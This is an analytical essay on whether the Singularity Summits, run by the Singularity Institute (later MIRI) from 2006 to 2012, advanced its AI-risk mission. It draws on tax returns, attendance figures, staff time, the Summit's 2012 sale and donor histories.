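# Whether the Singularity Summits served the Singularity Institute's AI risk mission

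## What were the Singularity Summits, and what did the institute want from them?

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference on artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. A small American charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, ran it from 2006 to 2012, at first in the San Francisco Bay Area and later in New York as well. A typical Summit put about 25 speakers on stage over two days, and their subjects ranged from robotics and brain-computer interfaces to regenerative medicine, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the name the charity has used since January 2013.)

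The institute's own concern was much narrower: AI risk, the danger that machines more capable than people will act against human interests, up to causing human extinction. At the end of 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate business and technology education organisation. It is hard to tell whether seven years of running a broad futurist conference had helped the charity address AI risk, even though the Summits drew crowds and press coverage.

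### The institute and its people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive sooner. MIRI acknowledges this in its own history, and dates the change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realised that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem. The institute then turned most of its research effort to that problem. It called the solution Friendly AI, meaning a superhuman AI designed to have stable goals that are good for people.

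The change was less clear in the institute's tax returns. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute gave its mission there as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from its founding until 2006, and didn't add the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology until 2010. So throughout the Summit years, the institute still hoped that somebody, possibly its own staff, would build a safe AI before anybody built an unsafe one. That plan involved some enthusiasm for the technology, which made a conference full of enthusiasts less strange for the institute to run than it would be for today's MIRI, which calls for a halt to AI development.

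The Summit began under Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 to early 2009. During his tenure the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area and won the support of Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the board of advisors in February 2006, three months before the first Summit. Michael Vassar took over as president in February 2009 and left in 2012. Amy Willey (later Amy Willey Labenz) started as an intern in September 2009, became chief operating officer the following April, and was executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser also started as an intern, in April 2011, and was executive director by November.

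The institute was small. In February 2011, staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that it spent around $500,000 a year and had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Karnofsky's (2011) notes of the interview list four full-time employees with salaries from about $36,000 to $80,000. Both sides agreed that the figures were rough, and the spending figure was lower than the expenses on the institute's Form 990s, the annual returns that US charities file publicly. These show $644,669 in 2010 and $955,744 in 2011, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Staff may have left the Summit out of their total because they considered it self-funding. On any of these numbers, a two-day event for 800 people or more was a large undertaking for an organisation with so few employees.

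### One word, three ideas

Much of the difficulty in judging the Summit comes from the word "singularity" in its name. At the 2007 event, Yudkowsky gave a talk on the "three major schools" of thought about the singularity. His essay from the same month, Yudkowsky (2007), describes the schools and distinguishes a modest core claim from a strong one for each.

The first school, accelerating change, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the next few decades should bring more change than the last few did. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, and a careful forecaster can use them to estimate when a given invention, including AI, will arrive. The best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

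The second, the event horizon, comes from Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who coined the term. Human brains have produced all technological progress so far. Once there are smarter minds than ours, the future becomes different in kind. Strong version: nobody can predict anything about it, because to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that smart yourself. (To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level.)

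The third is the intelligence explosion, a view Yudkowsky holds and traces to the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far above the human level before it reaches physical limits.

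The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims mostly conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 might assume that Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, continues after smarter-than-human AI arrives. According to the event horizon school, no such forecast is possible. According to the intelligence explosion school, progress would be much faster than the old curve predicts. Yudkowsky complained of people who mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

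None of the three claims settles whether the outcome will be good, so a Singularity Summit could attract both people who had read Kurzweil and hoped for longer life and people who feared that an intelligence explosion would kill everyone. The organisers knew this from the start. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded the press release for the first Summit to a mailing list. In it, Kurzweil predicted a civilisation billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. Todd Davies of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, the host, observed that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was to ask whether superintelligence would reduce existential risks, and Yudkowsky was to ask how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

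Using a single word for all this made room for people with different views, but it also made the institute easy to misread. In April 2006, in the comments on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, a reader named Kip Werking remarked that the institute's members seemed far too confident of a happy outcome. Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, was baffled and said everyone there was "horribly afraid" of disaster. Werking then quoted the institute's own website, which gave its purpose as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". Emerson conceded that some of the text was four or five years out of date and suggested reading "Friendly AI" wherever it had "singularity".

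Werking was only one reader, though a fairly well-informed one, and held to the main objection: if the thing is so dreadful, why not try to delay it, even by a day? The institute's answer, which Werking had already stated, was that a group that cares about safety had better get there before a group that does not. That takes some explaining, and few people would work it out from a conference poster. The confusion in this case also predates the Summits and came from the institute's older writing, so Kurzweil's presence on the programme does not fully explain it. Four years later, at least one source confused the institute with the Summit. Xconomy's *The Singularity Summit* (2010), an event listing on a technology news site, credits Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the institute in 2006, although what they had helped to found was the Summit.

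### The seven Summits

Attendance figures are uncertain, and most come from people with a reason to overstate them. The first Summit, in 2006, filled more than 1,800 seats at Stanford and had another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to a publicist's post in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. It was a free one-day event, formally Stanford's and only co-sponsored by the institute. If that figure is right, it drew the biggest crowd of the seven Summits. That is hard to reconcile with *SIAI—An Examination*, an outsider's review of the institute's tax returns, in which Reinhart (2011) describes the 2010 Summit as "purported to be" the largest up to then.

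Two sources give different attendance figures for the 2007 summit. Steve Omohundro, a speaker who sat on the institute's advisory board, put it at about 1,000 people, including over 40 media outlets, in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). The journalist Ronald Bailey reported "600 or so" in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), written for *Reason* magazine. According to a commenter under Yudkowsky's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), ticket sales in 2007 came to $50,000 and a ticket cost $50, which makes about 1,000 tickets. Omohundro may therefore have given the number of people who signed up, and Bailey the number in the room.

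The 2008 Summit moved to a small theatre in San Jose, and Reinhart describes the 2009 one as larger. Forbes (2009) put attendance in New York that year at more than 800. For 2010 and 2011, the best sources are the institute's general statements about attendance, which vary between "over 800" and "about 1,000". The 2012 figure predates the event and comes from RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012).

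| Year | Place | Estimated attendance | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Over 1,800 | Free |
| 2007 | San Francisco | 600 to 1,000 | $50 |
| 2008 | San Jose | Fewer than in 2009 | Paid |
| 2009 | New York | Over 800 | Paid ($498 for the weekend) |
| 2010 | San Francisco | 800 to 1,000 | Paid |
| 2011 | New York | 800 to 1,000 | Paid |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Over 800 expected | Paid |

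A ticket to the 2007 Summit cost $50, which covered two days, two lunches and a reception, although Reinhart mistakenly says the Summit was free until 2008. The price rose tenfold between 2007 and 2009. The Summits also had an online audience, and Reinhart put the number of people who watched recordings in the hundreds of thousands.

### What the organisers said they wanted, 2006 to 2010

The first stated aims were about AI and fairly specific. In its 2006 press release, the institute said its main goal was to ensure the creation of beneficial AI, by fostering a community of gifted researchers and the funding to support them. Emerson said more bluntly in the exchange with Werking that the institute needed to hire extremely gifted people to find out whether Friendly AI was possible at all, and that it first needed "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy" to hire them. A conference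 at Stanford with famous speakers could plausibly supply the last three.

A year later the emphasis was on awareness. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) told the press that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues and that it was essential to widen the discussion, "which is why I have created the summit". The theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Emerson deliberately kept the price low to attract a large number of people, and the institute listed the Summit under educational outreach.

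By 2008 the institute also wanted the Summits to raise money. Announcing that year's event, Yudkowsky asked readers not to post angry comments about the registration fee. He explained that past Summits had succeeded in the media but not at fundraising, so Emerson and colleagues were trying something different. Donors including Thiel would add two dollars for every dollar of registrations. The official purpose also changed to building "a visionary community" for dialogue and action on long-term issues that might transform the world, with no mention of AI.

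The 2009 press release, which McCabe sent to the same mailing list in *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), uses nearly the same formula. Vassar, by then president, gave two reasons for that year's changes in an article on Kurzweil's news site, KurzweilAI, also titled *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). New York would open the Summit to the East Coast and Europe, and the programme would widen to include mind uploading, life extension, quantum computing, human enhancement, forecasting and the future of the scientific method. Vassar did not mention the dangers of AI in either reason.

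By 2010 the event website offered to "further the understanding of a controversial idea". An invitation posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a charity concerned with technological dangers, described the ticket as a tax-deductible donation, almost all of which went to the institute's research and academic work. But six months after the event, staff told Karnofsky that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". A slight surplus would mean that most of the ticket money was spent on the conference, which is hard to reconcile with the invitation.

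Read in order, these statements shift from AI and its dangers towards community, breadth and income. But they are mostly sales copy, and a focus on human extinction would probably not have helped sell $498 tickets, so the institute's private aims may well have been steadier than its public ones. The interview with Karnofsky is better evidence of how staff thought. When asked to lay out everything the institute was doing, they described books, papers, a fellowship programme and a proposed panel on questions such as nutrition, but mentioned the Summit only when Karnofsky asked about money. Staff did name "evangelism" as one of their broad aims, meaning getting more people interested and preparing the ground for a team that could build Friendly AI. The Summit would fit that aim, but nobody makes the connection in Karnofsky's notes.

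### The strategic plan of August 2011

Six months later, the Singularity Institute set out three core strategies in its *Strategic Plan* (2011): solve research problems in Friendly AI, "mobilize additional human capital and other resources", and make the organisation work better. The Summit is the first item under the second strategy. The institute planned to continue it because it was "beginning to yield a profit while also reaching more people with our message". It hoped to find corporate sponsors, and to hold Summits abroad, perhaps in Australia, if they could cover their costs.

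The plan also lists four priorities for 2011–2012. The Summit comes last, after public research, outreach and fundraising among sympathetic communities, and better management. In a one-sentence entry, the institute wrote that the Summit "spreads our core message, raises funds, and sometimes brings new top-level researchers" to problems related to AI. As examples of such researchers, it named the philosopher David Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller, who had all spoken at Summits and "gone on to produce important work" relevant to its mission.

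The institute was candid to write "sometimes" in a document meant partly for donors. The word stands out more because the institute wrote in the same list that the rationality community "has been a critical source of funding and talent". That community was the people around LessWrong, a website on clear thinking that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. The institute claimed nothing so strong for the Summit, but it did say the Summit could keep growing without additional funds, even if donations stayed flat.

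To concentrate on Friendly AI, the institute proposed handing its rationality training over to a new organisation. When LessWrong readers discussed the plan under *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), one pointed out a weakness by asking why the same reasoning didn't apply to the Summit. Someone reading in slightly bad faith might infer that the training had opponents inside the institute and the Summit didn't.

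The replies defended the spin-off more than the Summit. One commenter argued that people who gave to the institute expected their money to go to AI research and related matters, "including the summits", and that improving human reasoning was a different goal. Another guessed that rationality training could grow into a programme in every major city and take up the institute's attention. Someone from the institute replied that it might spin off the Summit too "at some point", but that the training was the higher priority. The reader answered that they had not been calling for the institute to drop the Summit, but that the plan needed to explain how the Summit fitted the new focus when the training did not. Nobody in the thread explained this, and the institute sold the Summit fifteen months later.

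### How to judge the claims

Reinhart, who had no tie to the institute, made the fullest case for the Summit at the time. Reinhart argued that a well-run conference draws press coverage, which makes strange ideas familiar, and that experts who were afraid of ridicule then feel free to work on them. Attendees also meet each other, including some who have money. Reinhart thought losing the Summit "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future", but admitted that conferences are hard to evaluate because many of the benefits come later and elsewhere. The evidence in the review is mostly attendance figures, magazine articles and a budget that had just moved into surplus. It shows that people noticed the Summit, but not whether anyone changed careers, gave money or took AI risk more seriously because of it.

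Each benefit the institute claimed needs three checks: whether it happened, whether the Summit caused it, and what the Summit displaced or damaged. The accounts show whether some of the benefits happened. Deciding whether the Summit caused them requires judging what would have happened without it. Omohundro's talk at the 2007 Summit, for example, was already about self-improving AI, so the Summit cannot simply be credited with Omohundro's later work. Reinhart reckoned that any donation the Summit inspired was "effectively free", since the event covered its costs. That holds only if Willey and the rest of a very small staff had no better use for the hours they spent on it, and if the audience took away the institute's message rather than Kurzweil's.

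## Did the Summits pay for themselves once staff time is counted?

The Summit lost money in 2007 and seems to have made its first small surplus in 2010. Counting half of one organiser's salary would probably have erased that surplus. In December 2012 the institute sold the event, apparently for more than any Summit had taken in ticket sales. The sale probably brought the total for the seven years to about break-even or somewhat better.

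The evidence for all this is thin because the return data don't list the Summit separately. The closest figure is programme service revenue, which is what a charity earns from activities such as selling tickets, rather than from gifts. Reinhart wrote in *SIAI* that all such revenue up to then came from the Summit. The later returns are consistent with this, since programme revenue in ProPublica's data fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, the first year after the sale.

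Programme revenue is an imperfect measure of Summit income. It would also include any fees from the two rationality training camps the institute ran in 2011. It may also omit some ticket money that was recorded as gifts, since at least one invitation to the 2010 Summit described the ticket as a tax-deductible donation.

### Tickets and direct costs, year by year

In this table, programme revenue stands in for Summit income from 2010 onwards.

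| Year | Ticket price | Summit income | Direct cost or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Free | None | Cost unknown |
| 2007 | $50 | About $50,000 | Cost $101,577 |
| 2008 | Paid | Unknown | No surplus |
| 2009 | $498 | Unknown | No surplus |
| 2010 | Up to $685 | $158,891 | Small surplus |
| 2011 | $585 | $282,134 | Unknown |
| 2012 | $635 in August | $295,086 | Unknown |

Only the 2007 Summit has a known cost, $101,577. Reinhart took this figure from that year's tax return, where the institute had spread it over several sections. Ticket sales of about $50,000 covered half the cost, so the institute's donors in effect paid about $50 for every ticket sold.

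The next two years are harder to reconstruct. For 2008 the institute filed the short version of the return, Form 990-EZ. It ran a deficit that year, the only one in the period Reinhart examined, but Reinhart attributed it to spending left over from a good 2007 rather than to the Summit. In 2009 the ticket price jumped and the event grew, while the institute's total spending fell.

Few people can have paid the top price. If 800 to 1,000 people came in 2010, the institute took in $159 to $199 per person, when a ticket cost up to $685. In 2011 it took in $282 to $353 per person, when the list price was $585. Speakers, journalists and volunteers presumably got in free, and the institute offered LessWrong readers $100 off in 2011. Fewer people may also have come than the institute said.

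Tickets had to cover most of the cost because the Summit had few sponsors, although the Singularity Institute had accepted sponsorship since 2008. In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked why Summit tickets cost so much more than tickets to a fan convention or to a $65 conference on science and scepticism. Someone from the institute answered that the Summit did not yet have much corporate sponsorship or many paid booths, and that its speakers were better known. The institute was still looking for corporate sponsors in August 2011.

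### How large was the surplus?

Two sources report a surplus in 2010. Staff told Karnofsky in an interview that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", and Reinhart praised the surplus as "a significant achievement". These reports are probably not independent. Reinhart did not yet have the 2010 return and had relied on conversations with people at the institute for other facts about that year, so the news of a surplus most likely came from them too.

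It is possible to make a rough guess at the amount, starting from the $500,000 or so that staff gave as their total yearly expenses. They also listed the main items:

- The four full-time salaries came to $226,000.
- The Fellows programme, which housed visiting researchers and paid some of them, cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year.

Together these make $406,000. That leaves $94,000 of the $500,000 for everything else, which is too little to include a conference that took in $159,000 and barely made a profit. So the $500,000 almost certainly excludes the Summit. The return for 2010 lists total expenses of $644,669. If the difference of about $145,000 was the direct cost of the Summit, the event made about $14,000.

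That number deserves little weight, because the staff's total was a round figure and a 10% error in it would be more than three times the surplus. The estimate is at least consistent with the word "slightly". The list also includes Willey's $50,000 among the general salaries, so the surplus that staff described very likely left out the pay of the person who organised the event.

The profit reported in the institute's August 2011 plan adds little, because that year's Summit was still two months away and the figure can only be the 2010 surplus. The returns for 2011 and 2012 give income but not the Summit's cost. Programme revenue rose by $123,000 in 2011, but total expenses rose by $311,000, leaving the institute $9,388 short for the year. Some of the added expense must have come from the New York Summit and some from growth elsewhere in the institute.

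The Summit's cost can't be isolated by comparing the institute's accounts before and after the event ended, because other activities and staff left around the same time. Total expenses fell by $612,000, from $1.31 million in 2012 to $702,000 in 2013, while programme revenue fell by only $294,000. If the Summit accounted for both changes, it had been losing more than $300,000 a year. But the rationality training also left the institute's books around this time, when it became a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, and several staff left as well. A loss of that size would also be hard to reconcile with everything else the institute said about the event.

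### Paying before the money came in

A conference that breaks even can still strain a small charity, which has to pay for a venue well before the last tickets sell. In its strategic plan, the Singularity Institute admitted to "recurring cash-flow pinches", which it attributed to payroll and renting event spaces. It wanted lines of credit to smooth them out.

The institute did not always tell donors that the Summit could grow without additional funds. In a 2011 fundraising drive with a target of $250,000, it asked for help to fund its research programme "and stage the upcoming Singularity Summit". It may have needed donations only to cover deposits until the ticket money arrived, or it may have mentioned the Summit just to advertise it. Either way, the Summit was not as separate from the rest of the budget as "self-funding" suggests.

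The Summits also carried some financial risk. If half as many tickets had sold in 2011 and costs had stayed the same, the institute would have lost about $141,000 in income, a third of its net assets at the end of that year. No shortfall like that happened in any year for which there are figures, but a fair account of the Summits' cost would include the chance of one.

### The institute hardly tracked its costs

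There is so much guesswork partly because the institute itself did not know the answers. In May 2012 Muehlhauser, by then executive director, listed what had changed since the previous September and wrote that before then there had been "almost no detailed tracking" of what major projects cost, including the Summit. The only exception Muehlhauser named was Willey's tracking of the 2011 Summit.

If that is right, nobody had tracked a Summit's costs in detail when staff told Karnofsky that the Summit was in surplus. But Muehlhauser added that things had been improving before September 2011. He credited Willey, whom the institute hired in December 2009, with starting to track Summit expenses and look for sponsors, and with compiling monthly financial reports from December 2010. So staff may have based the claim on some figures. These would have covered bills and ticket sales but not staff hours,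 because staff did not keep work logs before Muehlhauser's changes.

For a time, the institute failed to notice a theft of $118,803, more than the whole 2007 Summit had cost. According to Timelines, Willey uncovered the embezzlement in November 2009, while still an intern. Muehlhauser also wrote that the institute had ignored its accountant's recommendations. With bookkeeping this loose, it could easily have misjudged whether a conference had made or lost $14,000. Reinhart was much more impressed with the institute's finances, but still suggested that it itemise its programme expenses in more detail so that donors could make better decisions.

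### What the organisers' time cost

Willey, who organised the last three Summits, earned around $50,000 a year. If the Summit took half of Willey's working year, the institute had to sell 43 tickets at the 2011 price of $585 to cover the $25,000 in salary. If it took the whole year, the institute had to sell 86.

Both shares are assumptions, and the half share is a guess. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) thanks Willey and Vassar as chiefly responsible for building the Summit, but doesn't give their hours. Counting all of Willey's year is almost certainly too much, because Willey was also chief operating officer for most of this time, built a working board that began monthly meetings in February 2010, and played a large part in cancelling programmes that gave poor value.

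Vassar's share is even less clear. Vassar earned $60,000 as president, and the newsletter describes the Summit as one of Vassar's most visible contributions. But when Karnofsky asked in February 2011 what everyone was working on, staff said Vassar was working on the proposed expert panel on questions such as nutrition. The answer might have been different closer to the Summit in October.

| Assumed share of time | Salary cost | Tickets needed at $585 | Share of 2011 programme revenue |
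|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Willey's year | $25,000 | 43 | 9% |
| Half of Willey's, a quarter of Vassar's | $40,000 | 69 | 14% |
| All of Willey's year | $50,000 | 86 | 18% |
| All of Willey's, half of Vassar's | $80,000 | 137 | 28% |

The ticket counts are somewhat low because they assume that everyone pays full price and that feeding an extra guest costs nothing. At the average amount the institute took in per person in 2011, covering half of Willey's annual salary would have required 71 to 89 attendees. The salary figures also leave out payroll taxes, benefits, and the hours of anyone else who helped, such as the staff who dealt with the press.

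It is unclear whether the Summit paid its speakers, and LessWrong readers who discussed the ticket price in 2011 did not know either. Any speaker fees would have been ordinary bills, like the venue and catering. The institute would presumably have subtracted them before calling the event revenue-positive, so adding them to the salaries would count them twice.

Assuming the guessed surplus of $14,000 for 2010, the Summit lost about $11,000 that year if it took half of Willey's time, and $36,000 if it took all of it. Adding a quarter of Vassar's year to half of Willey's gives a loss of $26,000. To cover either of the two larger staff costs, the surplus would have had to be several times larger than "slightly" implies. The later Summits brought in much more and may have covered their organisers' pay, but it is impossible to tell without the missing costs. The earlier Summits also had organisers,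 first under Emerson and then under Vassar, and did not cover their bills even before staff time is counted.

### Was the outreach free?

Reinhart argues that the Summit's benefits came free because ticket and sponsor revenue had kept pace with the event's rising cost, so the event "doesn't really impact" the institute's budget.

Reinhart mentioned that the conference might have "logistic and administrative costs" but set them aside. These costs are the weak point of the argument, because the institute paid Willey and Vassar out of its general budget. The outreach took staff time, although it took no cash from other programmes, at least from 2010.

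Still, the correction weakens the argument only slightly. A loss of $26,000 in 2010 comes to between $26 and $32 per attendee, and less if one counts the people who watched the talks online. Few charities can get someone to sit through two days of lectures for that. Reinhart, who had worked on conferences in the games industry, expected to find that the Summit lost money, and even the corrected figures are a good deal better than that expectation. The outreach was therefore cheap, but whether it was good value depends on what the audience did afterwards, which the accounts don't record.

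Reinhart also argued that knowing how to run an efficient conference was valuable because the institute could use the skill for other events. This argument has some merit, but most of the skill belonged to Willey, who left the institute when it sold the Summit.

### Did the Summit crowd out research?

A more serious worry is that the Summit took time from research on Friendly AI, the institute's actual purpose. The institute had very few researchers, so losing even a modest amount of their time could have mattered more than a few thousand dollars.

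Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, was mostly writing instead of doing research. Between 2006 and April 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality. In February 2011 staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky was turning the essays into two books. Six months later, the Singularity Institute wrote in its strategic plan that he would finish the books "and return to Friendly AI research". The institute therefore attributed his time away from research to the books, not the Summit.

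The Summit did take some of the researchers' time. At the 2009 event, Yudkowsky gave a talk on cognitive biases and large risks, the research fellow Anna Salamon gave two talks, and Ben Goertzel, then director of research, gave one. Reinhart listed all four among the year's achievements, next to the papers. Preparing a talk takes days or weeks. If we also assume that Salamon spent two weeks on her two talks, that time cost less than $1,400 at the 2011 salary.

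The second check is whether research output fell when the institute had a Summit to run. In May 2012 Muehlhauser expected the institute to have more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all past years combined, even though it was also preparing a Summit for October. MIRI repeated the claim the following January, but noted that journals and publishers had delayed some of the papers until 2013.

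By the institute's own later count, its staff had four peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011, and its research fellows had four in 2012. Outside research associates wrote another four in 2012, but the count for earlier years covered only staff, so adding them would make the comparison uneven. Kaj Sotala was an author on three of the fellows' four papers, and the institute didn't hire him as a fellow until late 2012. Still, four papers in one year is a large improvement on four in twelve years, and it happened in the same year as what the institute called its most professional Summit.

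Someone who thinks that the Summit did displace research could reply that the institute's staff wrote three of the four earlier papers before the first Summit. Timelines records that a draft of the first was circulating in 2002, and that Yudkowsky wrote the next two, chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks, in 2005. From 2006 to 2011, when the Summit was running, the staff wrote only one peer-reviewed paper.

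Other causes explain that awkward pattern better than the Summit does. Yudkowsky wrote all four of the early papers, then spent much of the next few years on the Sequences. The staff also produced plenty of work that did not go through peer review, including conference papers and a long document on decision theory. The recovery in 2012 came from a change in how the institute organised research, which did not require giving up the Summit. Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in development that spring and was doing only 5% to 20% of the work on each, with remote collaborators doing the rest.

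If the Summit displaced any other work, it was probably management. Muehlhauser listed what the institute had lacked before September 2011, including a working donor database, a strategic plan, regular progress reports and proper bookkeeping. These are jobs for the president and the chief operating officer, who were both building the Summit. Muehlhauser thought that most of them needed very little money and pointed out that a beginner's handbook for charities recommends them. But they did need somebody's attention, and Willey's was divided in 2010 and 2011.

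This is only a plausible story. Willey was also the person who had started to fix the finances, and Muehlhauser blamed the long neglect on poor judgement in the institute's first eleven years, half of which came before the first Summit. Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody there had yet been able to run the organisation well. The institute might have neglected its donor database even without a conference. Still, the story suggests that the ticket table above leaves out part of the cost. Willey's salary measures what the institute paid for the hours, but a competent administrator was probably worth much more than $50,000 a year to an organisation in that state.

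### What the sale brought in

The December 2012 sale is the largest financial benefit traceable to the Summit, but the price is unconfirmed. MIRI said the deal brought "a sizable chunk of funding" and called it "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", where an exit means founders selling their company.

The best clue is the line for sales of assets in ProPublica's data, which is zero in 2010 and 2011, $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The data do not identify the asset, but the 2012 figure probably reflects the sale of the Summit. The institute's total assets were $439,304 at the end of 2011, and the Summit is the only valuable thing it is known to have sold in 2012.

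The figure for 2013 is more doubtful. It could be a second payment from Singularity University, in which case the total price was as high as $698,130. But a charity that records income when it earns it, rather than when the cash arrives, would normally have put the whole sale in 2012. The line also covers items unrelated to the Summit. In 2014 it shows a loss of $129,329, which might come from donated investments that fell in value before the institute sold them, and a similar gain could explain some or all of the 2013 figure. The accountant's review reports for those two years, which MIRI publishes under *Transparency and Financials*, are the most likely place to find a firm answer. Until someone confirms the price, about $332,000 is a reasonable guess.

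Singularity University announced that it would acquire the Singularity Institute's brand and the singularity.org web address along with the Summit. Some of the price must have been for the name, which the institute had used since 2000 and might have been able to sell without ever running a Summit. But the name would surely have been worth less without the Summits, which had made it familiar to the public.

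Even with these doubts, the sale was worth far more than the yearly surpluses. The $332,324 is more than the institute's total programme revenue, before costs, in any year from 2010 to 2012, and about 23 times the estimated surplus of 2010. If the Summit had continued and made a surplus equal to 10% of its 2011 revenue every year, which is a guess and perhaps a generous one, the institute would have needed almost twelve years to earn as much.

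The sale also changes the answer on staff time. The likely price of $332,324 works out to about $47,000 for each of the seven Summits, slightly less than Willey earned in a year. If each Summit took $40,000 of staff time, as in the second row of the table, the total would be $280,000. Adding the loss of about $50,000 from 2007 brings this to around $330,000, almost exactly the likely price. If each Summit took $25,000 of staff time, the institute would be about $100,000 ahead. These sums leave out the unknown losses of 2006, 2008 and 2009 and any surpluses from 2010 onwards, so the true balance could be tens of thousands of dollars higher or lower.

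None of that return was certain in advance. Anyone judging the Summit by its accounts in, say, 2009 would have seen an event that lost money, took up a tiny staff's time and had no prospective buyer. The institute's August 2011 plan does not mention selling it. The sale makes the Summit look like a good investment in hindsight, but it was partly luck that another organisation with "Singularity" in its name had money and wanted a conference.

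Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). A month later, MIRI described it as a special fund for Friendly AI researchers and asked readers for donations to pay for everything else. At the salary Yudkowsky earned in 2011, $332,000 would have paid for about four years of a senior researcher's time. If the Summit took some hours away from research, the sale could have paid to replace many of them.

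MIRI seems to have taken a while to spend the special fund. Its net assets rose from $752,290 at the end of 2012 to $1,778,189 a year later, while total pay for executives and other staff fell from $428,000 in 2012 to $301,000 in 2013. Pay then rose to $438,000 in 2014 and $629,000 in 2015. The returns do not separate the special fund from other savings, but if it paid for new researchers, it probably did so mostly after 2013.

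## Did the Summits bring in donors?

The Summits probably brought in a few donors, but the institute's two best-known backers, Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, seem to have found it in other ways. Muehlhauser credited the Summit with one donor by name, the entrepreneur Tomer Kagan. Nobody seems to have recorded how most of the other donors first heard of the institute.

One large donor could easily matter more than whether the Summit made or lost money. In 2007 Brian Cartmell gave the institute $75,000, more than five times the roughly $14,000 that the 2010 Summit may have made. Even a conference that lost money every year could have been good fundraising if it won over one such donor.

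### A few people gave most of the money

Reinhart had expected the institute to be funded by many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts, but admitted in *SIAI* that this guess was badly wrong. Three people gave a total of $323,000 in 2007: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Cartmell $75,000. Donations had begun to rise in 2006, which Reinhart attributed to new big donors. According to figures that staff gave Karnofsky, Thiel supplied between 36% and 50% of the money they raised in the year to February 2011.

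US tax law gave the institute a further reason to look for small donors. A public charity has to get at least 10% of its support, and preferably a third, from the public. Gifts from any one person count towards that share only up to 2% of the charity's total support over four years. If the institute raised $2 million in four years, for example, only $40,000 of Thiel's money would count. In 2011 the institute warned supporters that it was running short of public support. The Summits were an obvious place to find small donors because they were full of people who had already paid hundreds of dollars for a ticket.

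### Who was giving before the Summit?

Thiel offered the first matching grant in the winter before the first Summit, which he then helped to found, so the Summit can't have brought him in. It may have kept him interested, since he spoke at several Summits and gave twice as much in 2010–11 as in 2007. But he had other reasons to stay close to the field, including an investment in the AI company DeepMind.

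It is less clear whether a Summit brought in Zahra and Cartmell. Both made their large gifts in 2007, the year after the Stanford Summit, so it could have introduced them to the institute. The known figures don't give the month, so the gifts may have come before or after the September 2007 Summit. Neither donor seems to have said publicly how they found the institute. Both were still supporters four years later, when they were among the 19 backers of a matching campaign.

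How Tallinn became a donor is better documented. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), he says he came across the argument about self-improving AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote until 2009. He then looked for flaws in it. Staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal, had found nobody, and was now a donor.

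By December 2010 Tallinn was paying for half of a campaign to match donations up to $125,000. The other backer was Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software start-up and had been giving for much longer. Anissimov's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* reports that Tallinn gave because he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he considered the institute worth following "across 10 time zones". Tallinn spoke at the Summits later, in 2011 and 2012.

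Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn in 2018, recalled meeting him eight years earlier and hearing him speak at a Summit. Labenz was most likely thinking of Tallinn's 2011 talk and rounding the date. But Tallinn may also have attended the August 2010 Summit, four months before the matching campaign, and it would have been a convenient place to find people to argue with. Even if he did attend, he had already read Yudkowsky's posts by then.

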